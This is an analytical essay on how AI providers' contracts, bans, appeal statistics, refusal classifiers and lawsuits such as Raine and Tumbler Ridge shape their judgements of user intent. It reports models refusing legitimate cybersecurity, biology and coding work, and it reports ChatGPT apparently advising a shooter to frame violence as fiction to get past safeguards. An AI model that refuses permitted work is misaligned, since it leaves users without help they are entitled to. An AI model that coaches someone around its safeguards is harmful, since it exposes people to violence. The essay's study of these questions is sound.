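| OpenAI | The customer or its users knew or should have known that the output was infringing or likely to infringe | They disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant citation, filtering or safety features |
| Google | The customer knew or should have known that the output was likely infringing | It disregarded, disabled or circumvented filters, citations or instructions |
| Microsoft | The customer used the output in a way it knew or should have known was likely to infringe | It disabled or evaded filters or other safety systems, or failed to adopt required precautions |
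| Anthropic | The customer used the service or output in a way it knew or reasonably should have known would infringe | No separate exclusion, but the indemnity covered only use that complied with Anthropic's terms |

"Should have known" is the most flexible phrase here because a provider that relies on it only has to show that a reasonable customer would have seen the risk, not that the customer meant to copy anything. Suppose a marketing agency asks for a jingle "like" a famous song, and the song's publisher sues. The provider's best argument for not paying is that the agency used the word "like", even though the agency may have wanted only the song's mood.

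The exclusions about safety features can also be hard to apply, even though they look more objective. Customers sometimes make a filter less strict because it blocks legitimate work, and some providers let approved customers do so. OpenAI's exclusion also covered a customer who "ignored" a feature, which could describe a malicious user or a busy one who didn't read a warning.

The terms generally didn't say who decides whether an exclusion applies. In practice the provider decides first, because the customer has to ask it for a defence. If the provider refuses, the customer must pay its own lawyers until it can persuade a court or arbitrator to overrule the refusal, and a small customer may settle before then. The provider also holds logs of what the customer typed and which filters were triggered.

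A misuse classifier that looks for malware or pathogens has little to do with an ordinary copyright claim, but one that records attempts to get around safeguards is more relevant. Microsoft treats repeated attempts as a sign of intent when it scores accounts, and the same records could support an argument that the customer evaded its safety systems. Anthropic's indemnity didn't cover claims that arose from the customer's breach of the agreement, so a finding that the customer broke the usage rules could also help Anthropic avoid paying if the breach led to the claim.

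The business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic also required customers to indemnify the provider against certain claims arising from use that broke the rules. A finding of misuse could therefore both release the provider from a debt and make the customer owe it money. If a third party sued the provider for $1 million over what a customer did, the finding could let the provider recover the whole sum from the customer, provided the customer could pay.

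### Bans, refunds and liability caps

Consumer terms tie money to a provider's judgement more openly. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, the company owed no refund if it ended a subscription because it believed the user had broken the rules, but it would refund the unused part if it ended the subscription for another reason. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or close an account if it "determined" that the user had broken the rules, and made payments, including prepaid API credit, generally non-refundable.

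Words like "believed" and "determined" make the provider's own conclusion the test. A banned user who wants a refund may have to show that the provider didn't reach that conclusion honestly or reasonably, which is harder than showing that it was wrong. US courts generally expect a company to use such discretion in good faith, and consumer law in some countries requires more, but few people will sue over half a month's subscription.

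The provider also has little financial reason to ban ordinary subscribers. If a user who pays $20 a month is banned halfway through a month, the provider keeps the $10 for the unused half but loses $20 for every later month the user would have stayed. In the threshold formula, the k from lost business is much larger than the g from the withheld refund.

Prepaid credit can reverse this. If a provider bans a developer and keeps their $5,000 of unspent credit, it has been paid for services it no longer has to provide. The temptation is strongest when the developer was about to leave anyway, because the provider loses little future business. A rule that refunded unspent credit after every ban, minus any proven damage, would remove this incentive without making it harder to ban dangerous users.

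Liability caps limit what a provider must pay for a wrong ban. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service over the previous twelve months. A freelancer who loses a $3,000 job because of a ban could recover only a small part of that loss, even after proving that the ban was a mistake. Where courts enforce such caps, the provider bears only a fraction of F, the harm from flagging a harmless user. The previous section's formula then gives a lower threshold, unless a similar cap or a misuse defence also shields the provider from the harm of missing a malicious user.

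In October 2026, Anthropic began letting platforms and resellers identify the end customer behind each request, so it can now restrict or ban that customer instead of the platform's whole organisation. Platforms can also see which of their customers Anthropic has restricted or banned. This is fairer to everyone else on the platform. It also lowers Anthropic's k, since banning one small end customer costs it much less than suspending a large reseller. Anthropic may therefore act sooner against real misuse, but it also loses less when it makes a mistake, and the person it bans may have no contract with Anthropic to enforce.

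These rules and contracts show that providers have financial incentives, but not that anyone at a provider acted on them. Anthropic's billing change offers a rare chance to check, because on 24 September the company began charging for refusals in biology while those in cybersecurity stayed free. If the money influenced its decisions, biology flags should have become more common after that date, or Anthropic slower to correct them, compared with cybersecurity flags. Anthropic also released new models on 22 and 28 September, which may have changed what people asked for, so a fair test would run the classifiers from before and after the billing change on the same set of requests. Only Anthropic has the classifiers and records to do this.

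## What published enforcement figures show about errors and appeals

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's classifiers, but every six months the company publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from its rounded figures. The overturn rate is the share of appealed bans that the company reversed.

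| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate tripled, while banned users appealed about as often as before. Anthropic published the figures without explaining either change.

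Broader grounds for bans could partly explain the jump. In August 2025, Anthropic named only violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. But the wider wording already applied to the second half of 2025, so it can't explain the jump on its own. Two other guesses are that Anthropic started enforcing the country rule much more strictly, or that spammers created accounts in bulk.

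The overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. At the old rate of 3.3%, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in early 2026 instead of 42,000. Its systems may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The company may also have undone one bad sweep that hit a large batch of accounts.

### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate of 3 or 4% doesn't mean that at least 96% of bans were correct, as the invented example below shows. Two providers each ban a million accounts, 900,000 of which belong to spammers who created them in bulk and never appeal.

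| | Careful provider | Careless provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users banned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Ordinary users banned by mistake | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Appeals from users banned by mistake | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Appeals from users banned correctly | 33,500 | 25,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Overturn rate | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The careless provider and the careful one would publish identical figures, even though the careless one wrongly bans 20% of the ordinary users it acts against and the careful one 1.5%. Half of the users the careless provider wrongly bans never appeal, and its reviewers reject most of the valid appeals they get.

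Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems and handles appeals. Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and an increase in email. If some of the 398,000 appeals are still undecided, the overturn rate among decided appeals is higher than 10.6%. If half were undecided, the rate would be 21%.

Many of these bans also have nothing to do with intent. Anthropic bans people for creating an account from an unsupported location, so the total includes both someone in an unsupported country who only asked for help with a poem and someone who wrote malware. The total therefore can't show how often Anthropic is right when it decides a user meant harm.

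A low overturn rate isn't reassuring about bias either, since grudging reviews would also keep it low.

Social media companies offer a rough comparison, because EU law gives their users a second, outside review. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content decisions appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned 52% of the decisions they reviewed from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that in the second half of the year, very large platforms reversed 39.1% of internal complaints, while outside bodies ruled against them in 85.5% of 7,770 cases.

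The outside reviewers may have seen stronger cases, since only about one dispute reached them for every 3,000 internal complaints. Some of the platforms' losses may also reflect missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases, platforms can't or won't hand over the content it needs for an independent review. Most of the decisions concerned posts and product listings rather than whole accounts, so they don't show what Anthropic's overturn rate ought to be. Internal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN, and differences that large probably reflect the kind of decision and the reviewer as much as accuracy.

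### What other providers publish

Anthropic discloses more than its main competitors. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide counts of government requests for data and of child-safety reports, but no counts of bans, appeals or overturned bans.

OpenAI reports on enforcement in the EU, where the law requires it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures can't show how many people lost access. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on "accuracy and possible rate of error" that gives no error rate. The section says that trained staff usually review the violations that can lead to termination, and that a newer moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test. Users can't interpret that improvement without knowing how well the old model performed.

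OpenAI also reviews appeals against its own decisions. Under its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), a user can appeal by email and the company "may reassess". It may also act against people who misuse the complaints process.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the EU law. Its overview describes the classifiers but gives no error rate. The detailed figures are in separate templates, which Anthropic says don't always suit a service like Claude. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers services the EU has designated as very large, such as Search. Google doesn't appear to publish ban and appeal counts for its AI model, Gemini, that are comparable to Anthropic's.

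OpenAI may publish more data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes. Outlook Business reports that the company has four months to meet the extra obligations. But the designation doesn't guarantee useful figures. Google Search already has it, and Maynard notes that Google reported 17.8 million complaints about Search without saying how many succeeded.

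### How often recent models flag requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both real misuse and errors.

Flag rates also vary with the type of work, which the average doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when refusals were excluded and 55.56% when they counted as failures, so it must have refused roughly two in five questions. A chemist could therefore be flagged far more often than a novelist.

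Some early flags were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the question worked normally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

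Flag rates depend on a company's choices as well as its technology. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described classifiers that resisted attacks while meeting strict limits on false positives, but Anthropic later chose wide safety margins for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic said Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

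A published false-positive rate can depend on how cases referred to human review are counted. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that looks for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI model reads. The system can allow an item, deny it or refer it to a person. For the same test run, the false-positive rate is 11.70% if a referral counts as a flag and 1.51% if it doesn't. If referrals don't count, the system also catches only 0.80% of attacks, because it refers nearly everything suspicious to a person. OpenAI faces the same choice about how to count accounts that it sends to human review.

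### False flags on ordinary coding work

When OpenAI introduced its vetted access programme for cybersecurity, it warned that its monitoring could affect legitimate work by developers and security professionals while it calibrated its classifiers.

Many users complained about false flags in Codex, which could send a flagged request to the weaker GPT-5.2 or hide the answer. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (April 2026) referred to dozens of reported false positives. His later *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* counted at least ten substantial complaints on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July, several from people who maintain or defend computer systems. One user reported that false flags had blocked verification for the vetted access programme, which was supposed to be the remedy.

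These posts are complaints, so they can't show how often errors occur. Developers who had no trouble had no reason to post, many who did probably never posted, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what the complainants were really doing.

One incident is better supported because OpenAI acted on it. On 9 July, OpenAI changed the instructions for Guardian, a model that reviews the actions Codex takes. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) reports that Guardian then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to a developer's own private repository as data theft. OpenAI reversed the change on 13 July, and its release notes called the problem a "prompting regression". According to Vaughan, it changed the approval system again on 5 August.

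The quick, four-day fix is consistent with the theory that providers hurry to correct errors that annoy paying customers, but any company would hurry to repair a coding tool that stopped people from saving their work. The developer who received a "Cyber Abuse" warning over a data-export feature fared worse. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf promised to pass on the request for clearer warnings but gave no timeline.

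### Tests with requests that look alike

Several research groups have tested how well AI models separate harmful requests from legitimate ones that resemble them. They mostly tested general models and publicly available classifiers, so their results show how hard the task is but not how often a particular provider gets it wrong.

People also find intent hard to classify. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected 1,275 prompts that an automated classifier found difficult, and asked annotators what each user wanted and whether the prompt was harmful. Agreement between two people judging the same prompt had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Many such prompts have no agreed right answer, so a provider could settle them in its own favour without making a provable error.

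Ferrao and colleagues also compared classifiers on five public benchmarks using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.782, and the best existing safety classifier averaged 0.809. A small model that the researchers trained to state the user's intent first averaged 0.836. On a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.4 scored 0.676.

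Explaining their purpose may not help users avoid refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending live computer systems in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest.

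Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something riskier. To check, the researchers removed the statements of permission, and refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, because the researchers seem to have reworded only requests that a model had already refused, and a request can succeed on a second try even unchanged. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

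Small changes of wording matter as well. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. The ambiguous version came in five phrasings with the same meaning. On average, a model's answers were safe for all five phrasings in 53% of the sets, unsafe for all five in 21%, and mixed in 25%. An AI model graded the answers, and the test measured what models wrote, not whether a classifier flagged the user. If classifiers are similarly sensitive to phrasing, two people with the same purpose could end up with quite different records.

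A model with respectable results on a biology screening test can still refuse mostly benign sequences in practice, where toxins may be rare. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the benign sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. If only one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, as might be true of ordinary research, about one in 250 refusals at Opus 4.8's rates would involve a toxin.

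*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that providers shouldn't rely on a user's stated purpose, since malicious users can hide theirs. It proposes weighing a request's technical content instead, including how much it would contribute to an attack and how much it would help defenders. This is a sensible way to decide whether to answer, but the resulting flag would not prove malice if the provider later cited it, because the classifier never measured the user's intent.

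### Figures that would reveal a financial tilt

None of the published figures separates flags that earn a provider money from flags that cost it money. Anthropic already breaks down its child-safety reports by how it detected the material, so it could presumably break down its bans too.

The most useful missing figure is an error rate from a random sample. Someone with no stake in the result would check a selection of flagged accounts, whether or not their owners had appealed, and a selection of unflagged ones. The provider could then publish the error rates separately for groups in which its financial interest differs:

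- **Billing:** wrong flags in billed and free categories, before and after Anthropic began charging.
- **Customer value:** wrong and missed flags by how much the account spends, and wrong bans by how much prepaid credit the user would lose.
- **Appeals:** waiting times, undecided cases and overturn rates, also by spending.
- **Liability:** how many intent labels the provider recorded before it learned of an injury or a claim, and how many afterwards.

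The split by customer value matters more now that Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If those signals favour large or long-standing customers, small ones will get more false positives. That gap could be innocent, since a company with a verified security team may pose less risk, but it would give an auditor reason to ask how the provider chose the signals.

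The samples wouldn't have to be large. If 10% of flags were wrong in one group and 14% in another, checking about 1,000 flags from each would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. For comparison, Anthropic banned 1,000 accounts about every 23 minutes in the first half of 2026.

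## Lawsuits and bills in which an AI provider's liability depends on the user's intent

Providers don't publish how often they label a user's intent after an injury rather than before it. Lawsuits reveal some of these cases, because a sued provider has to tell the court what it thinks the user was doing. In the best-known case, OpenAI argued that a 16-year-old who died by suicide had misused ChatGPT.

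### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death.

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the family that October, makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one for defective design and one for failure to warn, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died. Under strict liability, the family has to prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless.

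According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If those scores were true probabilities, we would expect at least about 100 of the 181 flags to be correct. The system could have made the same mistake repeatedly, but Adam had described several suicide attempts. The law firm Tyson & Mendes says that perhaps the most startling claim in the case is that OpenAI could detect the crisis and step in.

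These flags were not intent labels. They marked a user who might be in danger, not one who was breaking the rules.

In November 2025 OpenAI responded with a misuse defence, the argument that a provider owes less or nothing because the user broke the rules or misused the product. In the filing, quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI blamed the harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family had quoted parts of his chats that "require more context", and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

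According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's side replied that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. The amended complaint has a more damaging answer to the misuse defence, alleging that in May 2024 OpenAI told its model never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed suicide, and that in February 2025 the company took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. If the first allegation is right, OpenAI designed ChatGPT to continue the conversations that it now calls misuse, though there is a reasonable case for keeping someone in crisis talking.

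The amendment also changed the family's accusation against OpenAI from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. That could raise the damages, according to TIME (2025), but the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. OpenAI's defense also depends partly on the user's state of mind.

Adam's family says that he was having more than 300 chats a day by April 2025 and that OpenAI did not stop him. The company called his use improper in a court filing after his parents sued. This fits the theory that a provider judges a user's conduct more harshly once it faces a legal claim. However, defence lawyers routinely plead every argument they have, so the filing is weak evidence of what OpenAI's safety staff believed.

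By December 2026, 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families can't rely on strict liability and have to prove carelessness. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge had let most of a family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

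### How misuse counts in product liability

A manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though the maker meant it for sitting. If someone uses the chair to prop up a car, the maker probably won't be liable.

In California, misuse completely defeats a strict liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, which lets the court treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Lesser misuse can still reduce the damages through comparative fault, which the state's supreme court extended to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). The jury divides responsibility by percentage, so if it sets damages at $10 million and finds the user 30% at fault, the provider owes $7 million.

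In its answer in Raine, OpenAI leaves room for both a complete and a partial defence by calling the use "unforeseeable" and blaming it for the harm "in whole or in part". The complete defence looks difficult, because a company that bans requests for self-harm advice, or builds a classifier to detect them, has foreseen that people will make them. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't foresee how one user would get around its safeguards. The partial defence is generally easier to establish, though many jurors would hesitate to blame a distressed 16-year-old.

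Different rules apply when the user hurts somebody else. In California, a defendant who shares the blame can be made to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and grief. Suppose a victim has $4 million of economic losses and $6 million of other damages. If the jury puts 70% of the fault on the attacker and 30% on the provider, the provider owes $5.8 million. If it puts 90% on the attacker and 10% on the provider, the provider owes $4.6 million. If the attacker is dead or has no money, the victim may be unable to recover the $1.2 million difference.

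Evidence that the user acted deliberately can therefore save a provider money, and the provider usually holds most of that evidence.

### Logs and labels as evidence

The same flag can help either side in a lawsuit. In Raine, the self-harm flags support both OpenAI's claim that Adam used ChatGPT for a forbidden purpose and his parents' claim that the company could see what was happening.

The date of a label affects its value in court, which is one reason to preserve logs with reliable dates. US courts generally admit routine business records but are wary of records made with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that its engineer, who had since died, gave after a crossing accident. The Supreme Court refused because the statement was mainly useful for litigation, not for running a railway. A provider that labelled a user malicious only after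 receiving a legal claim could expect the same objection. The other side could still use the label against the provider, since courts usually let a party's own statements count against it.

A label made before the accident is easier to admit as evidence, but it may be no more accurate than one made afterward. A jury could also easily take a high score as proof of motive.

### Copyright and the deceptive user

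Copyright suits also raise the question of who is responsible for an output. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms. The Times replied that it had only been looking for evidence of copying and had prompted the model with the opening words of its articles.

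OpenAI had a clear financial reason to describe the tester as a hacker. If ChatGPT produces copies only when someone forces it to, ordinary readers can't use it in place of a subscription, and OpenAI's users are probably not infringing much. But the underlying point has merit, because an output that takes thousands of attempts is poor evidence of what most people see, whatever the tester's motives. A court can also check the number of attempts, which it can't do with the label "hack".

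In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI proceed, including one that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. To win that claim, the plaintiffs must show that users infringed and that OpenAI knew or had reason to know about it, so blaming users doesn't necessarily help OpenAI. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, a sample large enough to be a much better guide to ordinary use than an argument about the Times's intentions.

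GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued that users produce the outputs through their prompts and should be held responsible for them. The Munich regional court rejected this argument in November 2025, reasoning that OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the models and was responsible for their having memorised the lyrics, and that the prompts that brought the lyrics out were simple.

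The ruling was not final when the court issued it, and its reasoning leaves some room for a misuse defence. Users contribute little to the copying when they ask for a song's lyrics, and more when they spend hours defeating a filter. A provider that wants to blame users under this approach would have an incentive to describe their prompts as elaborate or evasive.

### Tumbler Ridge, where a flag counts against the provider

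On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, and she opened another account. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

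In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, OpenAI's judgement about the user is part of the case against it. Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits, and teachers and students who had been at the school filed 30 more in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia also sued that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

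The ban proves less than the plaintiffs allege. It shows that in June 2025 OpenAI had concluded that the account broke its rules, but not that anyone there knew about the attack, which came eight months later. When the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, OpenAI said the account hadn't met its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The debate suggests that some employees saw a real danger and that the evidence was ambiguous.

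In a Florida case where it had no such record, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is much harder to make about someone whose account the company had already banned. OpenAI's monitoring therefore gave future plaintiffs their best evidence, which is the perverse effect Arlen described in companies that monitor their employees.

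There is no sign that OpenAI responded by monitoring users less. It told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it had changed its referral rules and would have reported the account under the new ones. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement like this to prove earlier negligence, which reduces the legal risk of fixing mistakes.

A misuse defence would also be awkward for OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If that report is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the evasion was unforeseeable.

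OpenAI has instead asked the California court to dismiss the suits because they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the case involves the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws. OpenAI also said the witnesses and records are there. These are ordinary reasons to move a case, but OpenAI may also have a financial motive, because Canadian courts generally cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000 a person. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

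OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal and ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. In Raine, OpenAI had complained that the public saw too little of the conversations, but it filed those transcripts under seal too. Privacy justifies some sealing, but a provider that chooses which chats to disclose partly controls how the user's intent appears.

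### A duty to call the police

The Tumbler Ridge suits rely on negligence law, which imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. US law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless there is a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court found one between a therapist and a patient who threatened to kill a particular person. The plaintiffs in the AI cases need a court to extend that reasoning to a company with hundreds of millions of users, or to find another basis for a duty.

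Legislators could also write a specific reporting duty, modeled on US law on child sexual abuse material. Online providers must report such material when they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. The same rule for threats of violence would reward providers for staying ignorant. A duty to report whatever they *should* have noticed would remove that reward but encourage them to report almost everything.

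Providers could end up reporting a very large number of users to police. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless user in 10,000. It would correctly flag 810 people and wrongly flag about 90,000, or roughly 111 harmless users for each dangerous one. Police couldn't investigate them all properly, and a visit from armed officers would harm an innocent person far more than a refused request.

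Human review can cut that number, but a provider can now be sued for reading too many chats as well as too few. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's review of private chats, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of them without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

A narrower duty to report might apply only after a trained reviewer had banned a user for planning violence. It would have covered the Tumbler Ridge case if that was the reason for the ban, and the police would receive far fewer names. But the provider chooses which reason to record, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could ban the same user for "terms violations" instead.

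### What the bills make intent decide

Lawmakers have proposed very different answers to the question of when a user's intent should protect a provider.

| Measure | What decides liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Whether a third party acted unlawfully | Recommendations to Congress, with no legal force of their own |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Whether the developer caused a catastrophe intentionally or recklessly | Introduced in 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
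| AI LEAD Act | Whether the product was defective, or a business deploying it misused it intentionally | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| California AB 316 | Bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The White House framework recommends that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A developer's liability would then depend on whether the user's conduct was unlawful. Such a law might block claims like those over the Tumbler Ridge murders, if "penalise" covers damages in private lawsuits and not only fines. It would probably not help OpenAI in Raine, because suicide isn't a crime. It also might not stop state governments from suing over a company's own conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard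 and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, with many claims that resemble earlier ones against Meta.

Under Illinois SB 3444, liability would depend partly on the developer's state of mind. As introduced, the bill would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and transparency reports. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. The harms in Raine and Tumbler Ridge were far below these thresholds. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

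A developer under this rule gains little by labelling the user malicious, since its protection from liability doesn't depend on the label. But recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so the developer could lose that protection if it had earlier flagged the account of someone who later released a pathogen. The bill would therefore give developers a reason not to keep such flags, or not to look for signs of malicious intent.

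The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the dispute in the San Francisco cases by treating AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that deploys a system could be held liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Ordinary users' intentions would matter less, but a developer would have a strong interest in finding that its business customer intentionally misused the model. The bill would also limit contract terms that waive users' rights, which would weaken arguments based on a provider's terms of use.

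California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A provider can therefore still blame the user, and losing the other defense makes its records of the user's conduct more valuable.

### Whether to shield providers from misuse they did not intend

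Supporters of a liability shield can argue that a provider often can't tell a criminal from anyone else. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and a company liable for the poisoner's crime will start refusing the novelist. Small developers, who can't afford large damages, may stop offering capable models. A shield could also let a company look for dangerous users without fear that its findings will be used as evidence against it.

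Opponents can reply that the wrongdoer is often dead or has no money. If the provider is immune, the victims bear the loss, even though they could not have seen the danger and the provider might have. Like the shield Ball proposed, immunity would also give the provider less reason to block harmful customers and more reason to label an incident as misuse.

US gun makers and sellers already have a shield of this kind. Since 2005, federal law has protected them from most suits over crimes committed with their products. One exception covers a seller who supplies a gun to someone the seller knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Because the exception includes what a seller should know, a seller can't keep the protection by deliberately avoiding finding out.

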